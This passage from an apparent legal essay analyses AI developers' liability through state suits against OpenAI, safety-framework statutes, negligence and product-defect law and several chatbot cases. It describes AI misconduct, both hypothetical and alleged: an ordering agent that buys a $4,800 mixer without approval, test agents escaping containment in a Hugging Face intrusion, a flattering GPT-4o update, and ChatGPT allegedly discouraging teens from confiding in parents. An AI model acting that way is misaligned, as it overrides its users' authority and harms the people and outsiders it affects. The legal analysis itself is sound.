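Florida also cites OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote computing power to a team studying how to keep very capable AI from turning against people. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to the state, the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines. A court would have to find out what total the 1% to 2% was measured against. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, which makes it hard to argue that the company was still on course to keep the pledge. Florida would still have to connect the broken pledge to some detriment to people who used ChatGPT.

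On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints share long passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also cite the computing pledge and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app.

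The states say that ChatGPT is not safe for children of that age. They allege that it has encouraged suicide and violence and given dangerous medical advice. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they told the chatbot, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The age rating, which parents use to choose apps, may be easier to test in court than a general claim of safety. Apple bases its ratings on a questionnaire that the developer fills in, so a judge could check each answer.

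OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. After Florida sued, it said its models decline to help with conversations that could "meaningfully enable violence", according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*.

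Fortune notes that everything in the eight complaints may have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since found that some of that version's protections do not work as intended. Better protections now would not make an earlier statement true, but they could affect whether a court needs to order changes.

The only ruling so far concerns which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI had the case moved to federal court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from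 misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). No court was known to have ruled on the deception claims by early December.

If these cases go ahead, courts in nine states will judge many of the same statements under broadly similar laws. That would be an unusually direct test of whether different judges reach the same answers, although differences between the statutes could explain some disagreement.

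Florida also accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, based on much of the same conduct as its deception claim. A practice can be unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". A judge can use OpenAI's own statements as a baseline for the deception claim, but has to find one elsewhere to apply most of those words.

The size of any penalty is less certain. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each violation if OpenAI knew or should have known that it was deceiving people. The maximum would be $10 billion if a court counted one violation for each of a million users, but $500,000 if it counted one for each of 50 misleading advertisements.

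### Documents on how a model should behave

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. Anthropic's constitution serves a similar purpose for its Claude models and explains more of the reasoning. Few customers read either document, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that either misled ordinary consumers. Florida mentions the Model Spec mainly to explain why OpenAI's non-profit parent belongs in the case.

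A plaintiff could use these documents to show what the developer intended. In product liability law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. If a court treated the Model Spec as ChatGPT's design, a plaintiff harmed by behaviour that broke the Spec would not need to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

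A developer's published rules would help courts judge flattery, which has no close match among human offences. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days and admitted that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", a phrase Florida quotes. Under OpenAI's Model Spec at the time, models were not supposed to flatter users. A judge could therefore find that the model had departed from OpenAI's intentions without deciding how blunt a chatbot should be.

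But the comparison with a cracked bottle has serious problems. A cracked bottle differs from the others on the line, whereas every copy of the updated GPT-4o had the same fault, which is closer to a design defect. A factory can build what its blueprint shows, but a developer can only train a model towards the behaviour it wants, and OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully match the document. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI even argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

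A plaintiff could instead use the documents as evidence of negligence. Courts have long experience with company rulebooks and treat them cautiously. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell on another audience member, who sued the opera house and cited its own rules on escorting people to their seats. New York's highest court held that a company is not liable merely for breaking internal guidelines that go beyond ordinary care. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by having no guidelines.

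Courts elsewhere often let jurors consider a company's rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard. A model behaviour document seems best used the same way. It can show that the developer had foreseen a danger and thought a particular precaution was practical. The jury would remain free to decide that reasonable care required more or less than that precaution.

### Safety frameworks that statutes require

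In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers first published these frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires any company to publish one if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

The company has to publish the framework and comply with it. The framework must cover subjects such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models, and responds to serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries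 out without meaningful human oversight.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish the results of its risk assessments and explain what role outside evaluators played. It must also send a state agency its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes these duties. The internal reports matter because a model can do damage before its developer sells it, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

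SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators added this exemption late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

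That maximum applies to each violation and depends on its seriousness. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The California Legislature's summary lists three grounds for it: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, and failing to comply with the company's own framework.

The last ground is the closest thing in AI law to Kagan's baseline. The attorney general does not have to prove that the company misled or injured anyone. The judge compares what the company did with what it promised in its framework. If the company promised to have outside experts test a model before release and did not, the judge does not have to decide how much testing is enough.

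Private plaintiffs may be able to sue over violations of SB 53 under California's Unfair Competition Law, as LASST is trying to do with the computer-access law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such suits even when the underlying statute gave private parties no right to sue, unless the legislature had actually barred them. A court would have to decide whether SB 53 bars them by limiting who may seek penalties.

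New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. Large developers will have to publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They will also have to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours of identifying them.

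Under New York's RAISE Act, the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act gives injured people no right to sue, according to the same firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

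### An agent that spends without asking

Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to order its supplies. The developer promises on its sales page that the agent "always asks before it spends your money". The owner tells the agent to restock flour and approves that purchase. The agent then decides that the bakery needs a new mixer and buys one for $4,800 from a seller who does not take returns. The log shows the owner's instruction, the approved flour order and the payment for the mixer, but no request to approve the mixer.

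The judge would check what the sales page promised when the owner signed up and whether the owner had switched approvals off. If the page said the agent would always ask before buying, and the owner had left approvals on, a single purchase without approval would break the promise, because the word "always" sets both the baseline and the threshold. If the developer had instead written "we train the agent to ask", one purchase would prove much less, and the owner would need evidence of how the developer had trained and tested the agent.

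The owner's simplest claim is for breach of contract or warranty. A seller who states a fact about its product as part of a sale is usually liable if the statement is false, even if the seller was careful. However, the developer's terms may limit what the owner can recover. A state attorney general suing for deception would be more interested in the developer's test results. If the agent skipped the request in 3 of 1,000 trial purchases and the company still wrote "always", it knew the statement was false.

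The result changes if the rule appeared only in a document on model behaviour. The owner probably never read it, so could not easily claim to have been misled by it. The owner could still use it to argue that the agent had departed from its intended design, or that the developer knew about the danger and could have easily prevented it.

If the developer had promised in its safety framework not to release any agent that skipped approval more than once in 10,000 test purchases, it would have exceeded its own limit thirtyfold by releasing this one. California's attorney general could then seek a penalty even if no customer had lost anything. The bakery would receive none of the penalty and would still have to sue for the price of the mixer.

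### Weak promises

If courts hold companies to their promises, companies may promise less or write in exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI then relaxed its own safeguards, it could say that it was still following the framework. Customers put some pressure on companies to keep making promises, since a hospital or a bank may refuse to buy an agent from a company that promises nothing.

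A legal duty to publish its rules stops a company from staying silent, but experience with privacy policies suggests it does little more. Since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy, and a site that breaks its own policy can be liable. Many companies responded with long policies that reserved the right to do almost anything with people's data, so they could follow them without protecting anyone's privacy.

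Laws that require developers to publish their own rules therefore need to set minimum content for those rules. SB 53 partly does this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but it largely lets each company decide how dangerous a model has to be before precautions apply, and what those precautions are. A stronger law would make each company name its tests, state the result that would stop a release, and record who approved any exception. New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to require some of this through its rules. Utah's voters did something similar for election maps by setting the criteria themselves, which left the legislature less room to choose a baseline that suited it.

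Minimum content would also help with promises that are too vague to enforce. OpenAI tells the public that safety is "core to our mission", and Florida calls this deceptive. Courts usually dismiss such language as puffery, a boast that no sensible buyer takes as fact. But context can make a boast more specific. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), an appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading when Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the claim affected what people bought. Florida might combine OpenAI's general statements about safety with the company's specific claims about testing, but it would be wise to rely mainly on the specific claims.

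A company can also promise little, keep that promise, and still cause harm. If the developer had told the bakery that its agent "may make purchases without asking", the owner would have no deception claim over the mixer, but the developer might still have been careless in selling an agent with no spending limit. So breaking its published rules should count as evidence against a company, but following them should not excuse it.

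A developer's ability to weaken its own published rules matters most to people who never dealt with the company. Hugging Face did not agree to let OpenAI's agents onto its servers, and no warning to ChatGPT's customers could have protected it. Outsiders like Hugging Face need a standard that the developer cannot rewrite, such as the precautions that careful companies across the industry take.

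## Weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents

Negligence law already requires a company to take reasonable care toward outsiders, whatever it has promised, so no single developer can rewrite the standard. Design-defect law often applies nearly the same test to a product, which is whether a safer version would have been worth its cost. In both, the jury weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. With AI, companies usually know what a precaution costs but may have little idea how much harm it prevents.

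### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known version of this comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York harbour when one of them, the *Anna C*, broke loose and struck a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with a cargo of government flour. The barge's attendant, who might have called for help in time, had been ashore for 21 hours.

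Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L), and the burden of preventing it (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

Suppose a company that runs AI agents could pay $200,000 a year for staff and software to monitor them. Without monitoring, there is a 2% chance each year that the agents will break into another company's systems and do $20 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $400,000. Monitoring cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $100,000. Because monitoring costs $200,000 and reduces the expected loss by $300,000, the company is negligent under Hand's test if it doesn't monitor the agents.

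The company can also use the formula to decide when to stop adding precautions. If a second monitoring team would cost another $200,000 and cut the chance of an intrusion from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would reduce the expected loss by only $80,000. The company can lawfully do without the second team, and if an intrusion happens anyway, the victim bears the loss.

Hand's formula provides a baseline and a threshold, two of the things the plaintiffs in *Rucho* failed to provide. The baseline is a company that takes every precaution worth its cost, and a company crosses the threshold when it leaves one out. Jurors seldom see the formula. Judges usually tell them to decide what a reasonable person would have done, and the lawyers argue about costs and risks.

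A company that records this calculation also takes a risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), the plaintiffs showed that Ford could have made the Pinto's fuel system safer for a few dollars a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million. A developer that wrote down how many people its chatbot would probably hurt, next to the cost of preventing it, would be applying Hand's test, but it would also be giving a plaintiff strong evidence against it.

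### When nobody can estimate the probability

Hand doubted that courts could put numbers into his formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that the burden was the only term that could ever be quantified, and often even that was impossible. He said that probability might in theory be estimated from statistics, but that these were never available.

The monitoring example shows how much depends on P. Suppose everyone agrees that monitoring prevents three-quarters of intrusions and that an intrusion would cost $20 million, but nobody knows how likely one is:

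| Yearly chance without monitoring | Yearly chance with monitoring | Expected saving | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025% | $15,000 | No |
| 1% | 0.25% | $150,000 | No |
| 2% | 0.5% | $300,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 2.5% | $1.5 million | Yes |

If one expert puts the chance of an intrusion at 0.1% and another at 10%, the jury must choose whom to believe before it can apply the formula. But it only has to decide whether the chance was above about 1.3%, the point at which monitoring pays for itself. If an intrusion could cost $200 million, that threshold falls to 0.13%. Evidence that the possible loss is very large can therefore make up for weak evidence about its probability. Better measurements of how often AI systems misbehave would narrow the range of estimates.

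A court can also treat estimating the probability of harm as a precaution itself. A company that could have run a cheap test before giving its agents internet access should not benefit from having no results. The jury then has to decide whether a careful company would have run the test, which is much easier than deciding how likely the intrusion was.

Developers will find it hard to claim that they had no idea such things could happen. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The paper suggests that the company could be liable for careless development. In the Hugging Face intrusion two years later, agents rather than a worm escaped a test, and they did far less damage. The paper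 adds that a court is more likely to find a danger foreseeable when experts and the companies themselves have warned of it. Such warnings establish that P, the probability of harm, was more than negligible, but they seldom establish how high it was.

### What other companies do

When jurors cannot estimate a risk, they can look at what others in the business do about it. If nearly every company in a trade takes a precaution, it is probably affordable, and the companies have probably learned that it works. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when his glass shower door broke. New York's highest court held that the jury could consider landlords' widespread practice of fitting shatterproof glass, but also had to decide whether that practice was reasonable.

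Hand had dealt with the opposite problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them into port. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand still found the owners of these two tugs liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

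His warning matters for AI because so few companies build the most powerful models. OpenAI's remark that every major lab has identified the same challenge is therefore a weak defence by itself. If every lab tests hacking agents behind weak barriers, they may all be careless. OpenAI would do better to argue that stronger barriers were not available or would have cost too much.

Custom also deserves less weight in a young industry. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, point out that custom is good evidence of reasonable care mainly because it comes from long experience. AI developers have had only a few years to learn from accidents, and they change their methods before most lawsuits are resolved. A plaintiff can still use custom effectively against a company that falls behind the others. If four out of five developers cut their test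 agents off from the internet, the fifth will struggle to argue that the precaution wasn't feasible.

### Statutes as a measure of care

A statute can settle the question of breach. Under negligence per se, a person who breaks a safety statute is negligent without further proof if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without lights, which violated a state law, was negligence in itself.

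The violation has to be connected to the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man practised medicine without a licence and injured a patient. The court held that the missing licence did not prove he had treated her carelessly. Similarly, missing the deadline in California's SB 53 for sending a risk report to the state would be weak evidence that a developer had failed to test its agents properly. Skipping a test that its safety framework required would be much more closely connected to the harm. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant the statute to protect the plaintiff, and many AI accidents will be far smaller than the catastrophes SB 53 covers.

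Obeying a statute usually does not protect a defendant in the same way. Most courts treat the statute as a minimum, but legislatures can make compliance count for more. For years, Michigan shielded drug makers from most product liability suits if federal regulators had approved the drug. Texas presumes that a product is not defective if it meets the federal safety standard for the risk in question, but a plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. AI companies that ask Congress for federal standards may hope for protection like Michigan's. Unless Congress provides that protection, courts are more likely to treat the standards as a minimum, so that violating them would count against a company but meeting them would not shield it from liability.

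### Technical standards

Engineers often write down good practice long before legislators do. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. The same year, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Auditors can certify a company that follows it.

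Both documents mostly cover a company's procedures. A certificate can show that a developer had a way of finding risks, recording them and assigning someone to deal with them, but it does not show that the developer found the hole in its test environment.

Hurwitz and Lu examined how American courts used technical standards in 107 reported cases. They found that a party almost never wins just by following a standard and rarely loses just by breaking one. The survey has limits, most of which Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge. They found the cases through keyword searches, and ChatGPT wrote a first draft of the analysis. One footnote also conflates two cases. The survey is therefore more useful for identifying the questions judges ask than for estimating how often they give each answer.

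Judges consider whom a standard is addressed to. Several have refused to apply federal workplace safety rules to machine manufacturers because the rules bind employers. Similarly, an AI developer and a hospital that uses AI could each object to a standard written for the other.

A standard is harder to use as evidence when it was published after the conduct at issue. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let experts use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. If NIST published a standard for isolating test agents in 2027, a plaintiff could use it to argue that OpenAI could have isolated its agents in July 2026. The plaintiff would need other evidence that OpenAI should have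 known how to do so at the time.

The same problem comes up when a developer repairs its own system. Courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the defendant was careless, since companies might otherwise put off repairs. They may allow the evidence if the company claims that the repair was impossible. OpenAI has said that it strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face intrusion, so a court might admit evidence of those changes if the company claimed that it could not have done more beforehand.

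### Choi's doubts

The law professor Bryan Choi thinks "reasonable care" may be too demanding a standard for a field that has not agreed on its methods. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he writes that people have tried for many years to define reasonable software development but have split into camps, with little evidence that any camp's method is safer than another's. He finds NIST's framework too vague to help. It lists broad aims such as safety and fairness, leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks.

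Choi suggests courts might treat AI developers more like doctors. A doctor who follows an accepted school of practice is usually not negligent, even if doctors of another school would have done something else. Under this rule, called customary care, an AI developer would be liable only if it departed from every accepted way of building AI. He argues that the rule would still hold developers liable for practices that everyone recognises as bad, and that experts would have to explain in open court what their industry actually does.

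The rule would be easier to apply. But it would bring back the problem Hand identified in *The T.J. Hooper*, because the few companies that build the most powerful models would largely decide what counted as accepted. Courts defer to doctors partly because doctors have licences to lose and boards that can discipline them, and Hurwitz and Lu note that AI engineers have neither.

Choi's criticism is strongest when a plaintiff challenges how a developer trained its model, since engineers may honestly disagree about what would have worked better. It is weaker when the complaint is about access or supervision, because people who disagree about how to train a safe model can still agree that an agent practising break-ins should not be able to reach the internet. A court that focused on such precautions would not need a general theory of good software. Choi also thinks AI developers may reach agreement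 more easily than other programmers have, because there are few of them and they use similar methods.

### Two tests for a defective design

In a design-defect case, the jury judges the product instead of the company's conduct. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the limit that California's highest court set in *Soule*, this test may not apply to much of what an AI system does.

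Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of a product's design against its benefits. Many states require the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design, meaning another version that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. For the agent that deleted a client's only tax records, the plaintiff might propose a version that moves files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them. The extra storage would cost little, and the accounting firm would have had a month to notice the mistake.

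This is the same comparison as Hand's, and Choi observes that product liability, which judges meant to be strict, has mostly returned to a reasonableness standard. But negligence and design-defect claims can still have different outcomes because the burden of proof can differ. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's highest court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody can estimate the risk, the maker may lose. In ordinary negligence cases, and in design cases in states that leave the burden on the plaintiff, the plaintiff is the one at a disadvantage when the risk is unknown.

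California's rule seems better suited to AI, because the developer has the test results and the records of how people use its system. The rule may be harsh on a small company that adapts someone else's model and has little of this information.

States also disagree about whether juries in design cases may hear evidence of technical standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a man had fallen from a mobile scaffold, and Pennsylvania's highest court did not let the maker tell the jury that the scaffold met industry standards, reasoning that this evidence was about the maker's conduct and not the scaffold. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's highest court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing what an alternative design would cost. An ISO certificate might therefore help a developer at trial in California but be inadmissible in Pennsylvania.

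### Is software a product?

Before using either design test, a court has to decide that the AI system is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found few rulings on software, and in most of them the courts seemed to treat it as a product only if it was part of a physical object. Ramakrishnan likewise says no state court has clearly settled the question.

A chatbot has some features of a service. The company runs it on its own computers, charges by the month and changes it without asking the customer. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to treat as a product a risk-scoring tool that New Jersey judges had used to help decide whom to release before trial. Nobody had sold the tool commercially, and the court thought it was closer to information or guidance than to a physical object.

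The plaintiffs reply that a chatbot, like a car or a toaster, reaches millions of people in the same form, and that its maker chooses how it behaves. This seems right for features that work the same way for everyone, such as age checks, memory and the rules for ending a conversation. It is less convincing when the complaint is about an opinion the chatbot expressed.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

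A federal judge in Florida drew roughly this line in 2025. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, had spent months talking to chatbots that play invented or imitated characters on an app called Character.AI. He became attached to one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later rehired them.

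Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, relying more on its users' right to receive speech than on any rights of the chatbot. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of model behind most chatbots) were speech. She said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

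Conway also allowed the product liability claims, so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had complained, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages properly. On the negligence claim, Conway found that the company owed a duty of care because it had released something that created a foreseeable risk. She let Garcia continue suing Google, which had allegedly contributed to the technology, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had deliberately inflicted emotional distress.

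The case never reached a jury. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related suits, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Ramakrishnan cites. The terms are secret. Hurwitz and Lu warn that early settlements like this may keep appeals courts from resolving the legal questions, though companies may still change their products to avoid more suits. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and it decided only that Garcia's claims could go forward if her allegations were true. But she never suggested that the dispute lacked a standard, and her ruling is good evidence that a judge can analyse a chatbot with ordinary tort rules.

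### *Raine* and the other California suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, offered to help write a note and discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

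The complaint makes its strongest point about design, alleging that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI could already make ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so the family argues it could have made ChatGPT stop these conversations too. If the family is right, the alternative design existed and OpenAI knew how to build it.

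A jury would still have to weigh a precaution's drawbacks against the harm it would prevent. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With so many people, even a small chance of making each person's situation worse would matter. But a rule that ended every such conversation would also cut off people whom ChatGPT might have persuaded to call a friend or a crisis line. A better design may be one that keeps talking, refuses to discuss suicide methods and brings in a human when the danger is high. An expert could test both designs on the same conversations, and the jury could compare the results.

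Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, three in San Francisco and four in Los Angeles, according to court records that Ramakrishnan lists. California's rules allow one judge to coordinate suits from different counties when they share important questions. One such question is whether ChatGPT is a product, and a single ruling would prevent courts from giving the plaintiffs different answers. Each family would still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to their loss.

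Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a man blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits in San Francisco in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix counted five private suits against OpenAI in that week. These cases vary so much that a single standard for "safe conversation" would probably fail. A jury can more easily ask what a careful developer would have done about medical emergencies, or about a child who talks of suicide.

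### The Autopilot verdict

A jury has judged the design of an AI product that could not fully do its job. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot software steering, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

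The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not suited to and did too little to keep them attentive, and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had settled separately and admitted that he should not have been distracted, according to Fortune (2025). He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

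In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

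The software was easy to treat as a product because it came inside a car. The jury could compare the danger with precautions Tesla could have taken, such as limiting Autopilot to suitable roads or watching drivers more closely, without needing a formula. A technical standard played a modest part, as Hurwitz and Lu would predict. The judge let Tesla rely on an engineering classification under which Autopilot only assists a driver, who has to stay alert. Tesla still lost, because classifying the driver as responsible does not prove that the maker did enough to keep drivers attentive.

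Tesla moved for a new trial, arguing that the verdict was contrary to "basic Florida tort law, the Due Process Clause, and common sense" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, supports the appeal, although he is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. In July he and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the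 $200 million in punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. No decision on the appeal had become public by early December.

The size of the award is open to serious argument, but the finding of fault is harder to criticise because the jury still put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee.

### Liability without fault

Some scholars would make developers pay for harm no matter how careful they had been, so courts would not have to decide what care was reasonable. Courts already impose this rule, called strict liability, on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives in a city. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care would remove it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits the community. Some courts at first applied strict liability to flying too, at least when a plane damaged something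 on the ground.

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the best-known argument for applying strict liability to advanced AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article due out in 2027. He says courts in negligence trials tend to ask whether a company skipped a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have built the system at all. Negligence law also does little about risks that nobody yet knows how to remove. Under strict liability, the developer also pays for harm from those risks, so it has a reason to look for new precautions or to wait.

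Strict liability would also solve much of the problem with Hand's formula. The court would not have to estimate the probability of harm, because the developer, which has the most information, would have to estimate it before deciding whether to release a model. But Choi points out that if the developer doesn't know how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost either, strict liability only adds a penalty.

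Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly because AI models can benefit many people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model that finds flaws in software earns its developer $5 million a year, provides outsiders with $50 million in benefits and does $10 million of harm despite every sensible precaution. People as a whole are $45 million better off with the model. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $5 million a year and withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer could keep offering it, because a jury can count the outsiders' benefits when deciding what was reasonable. A real drawback of his approach is that the people harmed would get nothing. A public compensation fund could pay them without making the developer withdraw the model.

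Weil's reply would be stronger for disasters too large for the developer to pay for. A company with $50 billion has little more financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion loss than a $50 billion one. He therefore proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a release carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1-in-10 chance of a small accident with the same cause. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the small accident happened, the developer's expected punitive damages at the time of release would also be $100 million.

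This is a clever way to make companies care about the worst outcomes, but the court would need to know the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Strict liability would spare the court from estimating an ordinary risk, but punitive damages would require it to estimate one that is far harder to estimate. The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the small accident did $5 million of damage, Weil's $1 billion would be 200 times the compensation.

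Courts are unlikely to adopt even ordinary strict liability soon. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. The appeals court refused to impose strict liability on the company that shipped it, because someone's carelessness had probably caused the leak and negligence law could handle that. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts usually do not apply this form of strict liability to makers of dangerous goods after they have sold them.

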